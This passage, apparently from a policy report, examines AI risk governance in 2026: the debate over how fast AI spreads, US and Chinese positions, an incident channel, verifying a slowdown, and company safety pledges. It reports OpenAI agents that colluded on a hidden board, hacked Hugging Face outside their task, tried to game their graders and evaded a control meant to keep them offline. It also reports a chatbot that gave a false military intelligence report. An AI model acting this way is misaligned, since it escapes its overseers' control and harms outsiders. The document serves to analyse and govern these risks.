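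The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is much less reassuring when applied to AI companies. They can use a new system the day it is built, while a hospital may take ten years to trust it. Anthropic's prospectus says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. According to Ma, by September 2026 swarms of AI agents had also hacked outside websites and communicated secretly on message boards. A defender of the normal-technology view can answer that ordinary security failures made this possible and that engineers can fix them, but these incidents still weaken the claim that people decide what access an AI system gets.

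Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of the point in a late 2025 article written with members of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon, that a secret burst of self-improvement would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that systems that modify their own code do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

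The normal-technology view is convincing about most of the economy but weakest on automated AI research, where people who want to slow AI development see the greatest danger. Even if the view is right, AI could still do plenty of harm. Experts on the forecasting panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the general public gave a 35 percent chance.

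### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has rejected the fear. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That August, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Officials have been harsher about Anthropic. During the dispute over military use, Trump described the company as "leftwing nut jobs", and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed.

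In September 2026 Trump said that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, promised not to "stifle" it, and ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence". He shares the company heads' belief in its power but, at least in public, not their fear of it. Someone who thinks this way would see an enormous gain from winning the race and little risk in running it. His government cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June, but a government that feared only its rivals, and not AI itself, would have done the same.

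Legislators' views are more varied. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but they were a self-selected minority. The surveys of researchers and forecasters are a poor guide to what legislators, generals and senior officials think.

The beliefs of China's leaders are even harder to establish, because outsiders cannot survey the Politburo. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. He did not say he feared losing control of superintelligence, and the risks he had in mind may have included unrest and foreign pressure.

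Chinese scientists have signed strong warnings at the international dialogues, but the organisers invited people who were willing to discuss the danger. AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others. This is slight evidence that Westerners are not the only ones who worry, but the group includes people from many countries, some of whom now work in the West. The London survey was in English, and only 8 percent of those who gave a country worked in China.

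The fear is strongest among some of the people building frontier AI in the United States, including the heads of rival companies. Most AI researchers take the danger seriously but don't consider it the top priority. The American president and his advisers dismiss it in public. Chinese leaders acknowledge serious risks but haven't made clear whether they fear the same catastrophe. The company heads need the president's help to hold their foreign rivals to any limits, but he thinks the country should press ahead.

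## Have the AI incidents of 2026 worked like the Cuban Missile Crisis?

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. Two months later the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The hotline of 1963 also followed a frightening event, the Cuban Missile Crisis. But Kennedy and Khrushchev, who could decide whether there would be a war, were frightened themselves, while the people most alarmed in 2026 were researchers and company heads, who cannot make agreements between states.

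### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and found that the agents had pursued goals together that none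 could have achieved alone. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

The attack hurt nobody, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He was alarmed because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone. He said that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Martin, a former US Treasury official, concludes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology.

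### How the alarm spread

Anthropic was already worried about recursive self-improvement before the July break-in. Its June report warned about the trend and suggested a conditional slowdown. The break-in gave people a particular event to worry about, though this took some time.

METR published its account on 26 August. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Martin reports that Evan Hubinger then echoed the claim. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's posts, and within 24 hours leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him that development should slow down.

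Martin gives two reasons for the alarm besides the break-in. Anthropic had just described how some users had tried to get help with research that could aid in building biological weapons, and more people were using AI and seeing for themselves how powerful it was. Kennedy understood the danger on the morning he learned about the missiles in Cuba, but the July incident frightened a wide audience only after investigators had explained it and an insider had resigned.

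### What Amodei proposed

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers could not study those failures in them, but now they can. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers used the time for alignment.

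He mainly fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's forecast, and METR's investigators could not confirm it because they were looking at what had already happened.

The essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what the others did. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Puel considers Anthropic's promise the first by an AI lab to act alone, but calls the measures modest. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

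Amodei also ranked possible agreements between rival governments by feasibility, ABC News reports. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require every country to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's order of difficulty does not match the levels of commitment used here. A treaty against AI-made biological weapons would be a cap, at level 5, while mandatory testing is only a duty, at level 4. The ban is easier because neither government says it wants these weapons, so giving them up would involve little restraint. Even so, calling the ban easier may be too optimistic. Two weeks before the essay appeared, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) called proposals for such an agreement "disconnected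 from reality". This pessimism has some support, because the Soviet Union built up a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned them.

Amodei cited the Cold War treaties that capped missiles as a precedent for the speed limit. He argued that they reduced the possible destruction but left each country with its deterrent. He thought slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise sacrifice little strategic advantage.

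This comparison is less attractive to the country in second place. A government with 1,000 missiles can still destroy an enemy that has 1,500, so it can live with being somewhat behind. It is much less clear that the second-best AI deters anyone. Suppose that American systems score 100 on some measure of capability and Chinese systems score 80. If both governments limit growth to 10 points a year, after three years the scores are 130 and 110, and China is still 20 points behind. If they instead agree to cap scores at 110, China can catch up. We expect Washington to prefer the limit on growth and Beijing to prefer the cap. Salib expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I freeze only after it had caught up in launchers.

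### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at the Beijing summit in May, as Chow notes, so an incident in July cannot have caused the dialogue. The incident channel was newer. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, worked on it with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the presidents' two-day summit, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

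The White House and the Chinese government then published separate summaries, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both presidents had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text commits the two governments to discussing machines far more capable than people, although the American name could easily give that impression.

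Another near miss may have mattered more than the one at Hugging Face. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report published on 18 September. It says that during the conflict between the United States and Iran that spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was wrong. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, so the story depends on CNN's four sources.

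Huxiu asks its readers to compare the dates. CNN published its report on 18 September, the negotiators met for eight hours in New York on the 20th, and the Chinese text appeared on the 26th. But as with Cuba and the test ban, the order of events is not enough to show a cause, and neither government has linked the channel to the report. Officials are also unlikely to have thought of the channel and agreed on it within two days of a news story. The report may have helped them explain why they needed one.

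The dialogue was due to meet by November, in Shenzhen according to Huxiu. It is unclear whether it met on schedule or what it discussed. In November Trump and Xi also reached an understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions that use AI. This is similar to the agreement Biden and Xi made two years earlier about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it fits the story of the cargo ship, in which a person caught the machine's mistake. But the understanding is not binding, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests that American policy on the subject was unsettled.

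None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI. On 1 December, Lifland was still urging the United States to try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### The comparison with 1962

| | Cuba, October 1962 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | The Chinese cargo ship, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was frightened | Kennedy, Khrushchev and their advisers | AI researchers and, later, American company heads | Not known |
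| How close the harm was | Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two | Little damage; the feared catastrophe would need more capable agents | Forces were preparing to board when an analyst intervened |
| What those people could decide | War or peace, and arms control | Their own companies' plans | Whether to call off one operation |
| Whether the rival was involved | Yes, and it knew | No | Yes, but perhaps without knowing it |
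| First agreement afterwards | Hotline, after 8 months | Incident channel, after about 2 months | The same channel, 8 days after the story became public |
| First binding limit afterwards | Test ban, after 9 months | None by the start of December | None by the start of December |

The incident channel came faster than the hotline did. The test ban took nine months, and nine months after the break-in will be April 2027, so it is too early to blame the two governments for failing to match it. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were already close to a treaty before the crisis, after four years of negotiations. The American and Chinese governments have no comparable history of bargaining over a limit on AI.

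The most important difference is who was afraid. Amodei and Altman can slow their own companies, but only governments can make a deal with Beijing, and Trump has publicly rejected the idea that fear should slow AI down. He and Xi may be more worried in private, but in 1962 each leader had seen the other's fear for himself. The September texts give "risks and benefits" equal weight, and a government with no fear of AI could have signed them.

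The harm was also much more remote than in Cuba, where the weapons were in place and the next step could have been war. After July, people had to imagine the same behaviour in a more capable system to be frightened. That fear may be justified, but it is easier for a sceptic to dismiss, as Amodei recognised. The cargo ship incident is more like the Cuban crisis because it could have led to a clash between the two countries' forces. Even so, a clash over one ship might not have become a major war, and leaders would have learned to fear careless use of chatbots in intelligence work rather than loss of control over superintelligence.

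In some ways, the Hugging Face break-in resembles the Castle Bravo hydrogen-bomb test of March 1954 more than the Cuban Missile Crisis. In both cases, experts were testing a powerful technology that exceeded the limits they expected and harmed outsiders. Unlike the break-in, Castle Bravo killed a man through its fallout. The test caused worldwide alarm, but governments took more than nine years to ban tests in the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, the alarm of 2026 could still matter a great deal, but its effects would come far too late on Amodei's timetable.

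### The incident channel and the hotline

The 1963 hotline only had to carry messages faster. Each leader could send a message whenever he thought it necessary, so neither government had to define an emergency in advance.

An incident channel needs more agreement than that. Berkowitz observes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. According to Huxiu, the channel was still only a concept in late September, and the two governments disagreed about who would decide that something was a serious threat to national security. China objected to letting one side set the threshold for reporting. The Americans had put Bessent in charge, but China had not clearly taken responsibility for its side of the channel.

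Still, the channel could be very useful in some incidents. If an American company lost control of its agents and they broke into a Chinese electricity network, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might assume that Washington had ordered it. A quick message explaining what had happened could prevent retaliation. But a government behind a real attack would send the same message. Beijing would be more likely to believe it if the two governments had already used the channel honestly for smaller incidents, which is a good reason for the "habit of talking" that Kelly and colleagues recommend.

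A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about, and the companies usually find out first. Shultz (2026) complains in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that OpenAI's new policy on disclosing incidents has "disturbingly convenient carve-outs". Even a fully informed government might stay silent, because an honest report would show its rival what its best systems can do and where its security is weak. Kennedy could use the hotline without revealing that kind of information.

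Both governments kept the channel separate from their competition. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. China attended the talks even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. It is encouraging that the two governments could agree on something while they were quarrelling, but they did so by leaving out the things that determine how fast each can develop AI.

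### Fear of losing the lead

Amodei writes, in the essay Shultz quotes, that any slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to overtake them. He thinks those projects might then lose control of their systems or, if they kept control, could use AI, for example in drones, to dominate democracies militarily.

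This rule may not leave enough time for his plans. If the American lead is eight months, companies can use up only eight months, but he hopes for an extra year or two. The rest would have to come from an agreement with Beijing or from policies that slow China down. Lifland thinks the shortfall is larger, because he believes researchers need many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. So he wants Washington to pause first and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

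Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464 in a ranking based on users' preferences. That gap means users would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time. But a company could be well ahead in automating AI research without scoring much higher, because the ranking measures which answers people like. The blog post *America First*, by contrast, claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether Washington could therefore set the pace of AI development alone. If that were right, even Amodei's rule would leave plenty of room for a slowdown.

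Amodei's critics doubt that the lead is worth so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy and engineers to build drones. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, in the passages about China, that it will remain a controllable weapon. This is a little unfair, since Amodei considers both possibilities for a Chinese lead. The objection is stronger against the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these dangers, which is hard to accept two months after the break-in. Shultz adds that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control.

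A long American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI with general human-level abilities, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. American officials may see a two-year lead as time for safety research, but Chinese officials may see it as the time they have left to act. Each government would then have a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on whether it fears the technology.

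NIPP makes the main argument against negotiating at all. It says China is behind in the most advanced models and the chips that run them, so Beijing gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. This seems to conflict with Salib's expectation that China would refuse a deal, but both could be true, depending on how well an agreement can be checked. Washington will fear that China is using the agreement to catch up if nobody can check it, while Beijing will fear that limits on the pace of AI development keep China in second place forever if inspectors can check it perfectly. Better verification would therefore reassure the Americans more than the Chinese, who would probably want something else in return.

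The companies face a similar problem among themselves. Martin calls it a prisoner's dilemma, but his description fits an assurance game, since he says that before slowing down, each company wants some assurance that the others would not take advantage. The blog post *an easy coordination problem* asks why four of the people who say they are trapped in the race, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, could not simply meet and agree to pause. It adds that one of them could presumably call the leader of China.

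The usual talk of an arms race does not answer this question. Part of the answer is that the company heads also depend on others. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, and Martin expects investment in AI to reach as much as 2.5 percent of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown would affect the whole economy. The company heads may also be less willing to pause than they sound. They could easily phone Beijing, but Xi would want to know whether Trump would keep any promise they made.

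### Checking a training run

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which companies keep in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could start by looking for those. A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, would ban large training runs, restrict some research and create an international body to monitor AI development. Governments could punish violators with sanctions and, as a last resort, by destroying their infrastructure. The proposal's supporters say that arms control has precedents for this, but the speaker admits that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

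Inspectors would therefore need to check how chips are used as well as count them. The same data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and run thousands of agents doing AI research in the afternoon. From the outside, it would look the same and use about the same amount of power. A ban on very large training runs might still be enforceable, because such runs occupy so much hardware for so long. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder to check, because some of the progress comes from agents that write code and design experiments, and inspectors would need to know what those agents were doing.

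Daley (2026) begins his warnings about AI in *Proving the Negative* with the dispute of early 1963 over how many inspections a complete test ban needed. The comparison is good because a secret training run, like a small underground test, is hard to detect from abroad. Governments would have to prove that no such run was happening anywhere in a very large country.

If American and Chinese negotiators copied the 1963 test ban treaty and left out what they could not verify, they might ban AI-made biological weapons but not limit recursive self-improvement, which frightened Amodei most.

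Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, because people inside a company can see what its chips are doing. This could work well among American companies, but between governments it faces the same fear of spying that blocked inspections in 1963. China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by Anthropic, and Washington would not want Chinese inspectors to see the best American models. The United States would also have to open many more buildings to inspectors. Bauschard cites estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although the counts vary with the definition.

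NIPP rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, like an industrial base, and that treating it as weapons to count and cap is a category error. The argument has some force, because a cap on AI might slow down hospitals and banks, which a cap on missiles did not. But it does not rule out a narrower limit on the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

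*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) gives the best reply to the pessimists. It accepts that the two governments will not trust each other, but argues that a pact can work anyway if they agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, they might agree that any model which can copy itself to outside computers must stay inside the laboratory until its developer has fixed the problem. Agreed warning signs would help with the uncertainty that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. The pact would still require inspection, because each government would need to be confident that the other was applying the brakes. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' appeal, asks the US government to help develop tools for such inspection, among other tools.

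### Waiting for something worse

The July incident may have been too mild to set off the sudden learning that Nye describes. The break-in killed nobody and involved one American company and one platform. On this view, leaders will accept limits only after AI causes a disaster, or comes close enough to one to frighten both the American and Chinese presidents at the same time.

Cuba gives this view some support, since two weeks of danger changed how the two leaders dealt with each other more than years of warnings from scientists had. But people who expect a useful disaster assume that it would be large enough to frighten leaders but small enough to recover from, and that both governments would blame the technology. If American AI agents shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Beijing might well blame the United States and fear its rival more. The cargo ship story could have ended the same way, with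 an armed clash that each government blamed on the other's aggression.

The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that managing superintelligence will look "More like the Cuban Missile Crisis than the NPT" (the Non-Proliferation Treaty). Treaties take years to negotiate, and the post says the NPT took three. It predicts that a president will make hurried decisions about China, recursive self-improvement and the security of AI models, using whatever plans are available, and then seek a deal with Beijing. Some of these decisions could be hard to reverse.

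If that is right, the preparations officials make before they are frightened matter most. Kennedy and Khrushchev had a nearly finished test ban to return to after their crisis. An American president who faced an AI emergency in early 2027 could send Xi a message, if the channel was working by then, but he would have no tested way to check whether China had stopped a training run or to show Xi that the United States had stopped its own.

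## Have AI companies limited themselves?

AI companies can slow down without a treaty, and several of their leaders say they fear what they are building. Since 2023, these companies have made public promises about safety, mostly about testing, security and reporting. A few also promised to stop training or releasing any model they could not make safe.

| Pledge | Date | What the companies promised | Who checks | Level |
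|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | To test models before release, protect them from theft and report on them | Nobody in particular | 3 |
| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | To add safeguards as models become more capable | Mostly the company itself | 3 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | To set limits on risk, and not to build or release models that exceed them | Each company | 3 |
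| White House Accord | September 2026 | To set up four layers of controls and audits | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | 3 |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | September 2026 | To give outside assessors employee-like access | The assessors | 3 |
| Anthropic's waiting period | November 2026 | Not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days | Assessors inside the company could | 3 |
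| OpenAI's proposal for common limits | November 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | 1 |

A company that breaks one of these pledges faces no set penalty. A regulator might accuse it of deceiving the public, and investors could sue a listed company such as Anthropic for misleading them. But a company can usually avoid both by rewriting the pledge before acting against it.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

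In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House, and nine others joined later. They promised to let insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks, to protect model weights from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated content. The commitments did not limit what a company could build, and the government appointed nobody to check that companies kept them.

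In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what each had made public. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

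A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its model weights unguarded, because no company wants to publish the details of its security. But competitors couldn't rely on the promise to protect the weights, because they couldn't see what precautions the company took.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The first signatories included Zhipu AI of China and Elon Musk's xAI. Each company agreed to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

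The signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and 12 companies had frameworks in place by the end of that year. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded these 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people, and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. The scores measure only the written policies, and a company with a poor policy may still behave carefully.

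Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish safety documentation until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### Promises to stop

A company safety framework ties safeguards to what a model can do. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone who has basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and decides which test results would show that a model has it. It also decides what protection such a model needs, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the weights. If tests show that a model has the ability before the protection is ready, the company should wait until it is.

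Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023 and said it would require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised their promises.

| Company | Early promise | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards are not ready | 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them. 2026: drops the promise to stop alone, and adds regular public risk reports |
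| OpenAI | 2023: release only models it rates "medium" risk or lower once safeguards are in place | 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: if safeguards are not ready, put development or release on hold, or add further checks | Early 2025: keeping to the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules. Late 2025: extends safety reviews to some uses inside the company |

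Some of these changes made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's reviews of internal use, for example, address a danger that the first frameworks mostly left out. But all three companies made their promises to hold back depend in some way on what their rivals do.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic had reasoned in 2024 that if a rival's model already endangered the world, its own would add only a little more risk. This reasoning matches the variation on the worked example in which a second racer adds no danger, so fear no longer restrains a company whose rival is racing.

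These clauses make sense for a company that wants to hold back but doesn't trust its competitors. However, each company decides for itself whether a rival has triggered its clause, so a single careless release could free all the others from their promises. They would then loosen their safeguards just as the danger was growing.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company no longer thought it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Less than seven months later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

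The frameworks have still influenced how companies release their models. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for such models to exclude some threats from its own staff. In July, OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to an agent. The frameworks led both companies to add protections, but neither cancelled its release.

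### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

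1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

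The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding an outside check on the controls and making directors responsible for the response. But it doesn't limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one. An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it to the board, which may still decide to go ahead.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the six companies already had several of its measures in place. These measures had not always worked. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had got around an internal mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the web.

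The signatories and Trump's circle disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text leaves room for later laws. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, a standing dialogue at level 2. These meetings could help each company learn whether its competitors would accept a limit, although competition law restricts what they can agree on.

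### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its finished form, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before the public can, and a model that its makers have failed to align could run copies of itself on company computers or sabotage the training of its successor. Apollo evaluates AI models and is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the idea. But the Hugging Face break-in in July supports its argument, since the behaviour behind it arose much earlier in development than the final tests.

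Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company began giving a team from METR employee-like access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in its offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they may publish their conclusions and that the company has no veto. It can, however, require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says some details would help criminals or competitors, which is plausible, but readers cannot tell how important a redacted passage is.

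Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. It also admits that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture may find this difficult, because much of its business is helping clients use AI, which gives it good reason to stay on friendly terms with a leading developer.

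In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous writer Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges's more important point, which is close to Karpf's, is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

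By the end of November, METR had already found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders could previously only guess at this number, which bears directly on how close recursive self-improvement may be. The evaluators have therefore made Anthropic easier to judge. They can't stop it from training a model, but they are well placed to notice if it breaks a promise.

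### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which lists steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and restricted its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

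Anthropic also reassigned dozens of engineers and researchers, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the reassigned staff included several senior leaders. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

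This delay counts as restraint by the definition used here, because Anthropic could have started training in November and would presumably have gained by it. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead. He also says that no incident forced the delay. If true, that makes the delay more impressive, but outsiders have only his word for the original schedule.

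Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, so investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt the company. The rise doesn't show that the delay did no financial harm, because investors may have expected better security to attract customers, or other news may have moved the price. But it is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down, at least for a delay this short.

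AI companies have delayed releases before. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI then captured the market with ChatGPT that November. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with public weights to run more safety tests, then released it the following month. Even a short delay was worthwhile because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. In both cases, the company chose how long to wait and could end the delay whenever it liked.

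Anthropic has introduced a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it immediately. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment that the company may extend.

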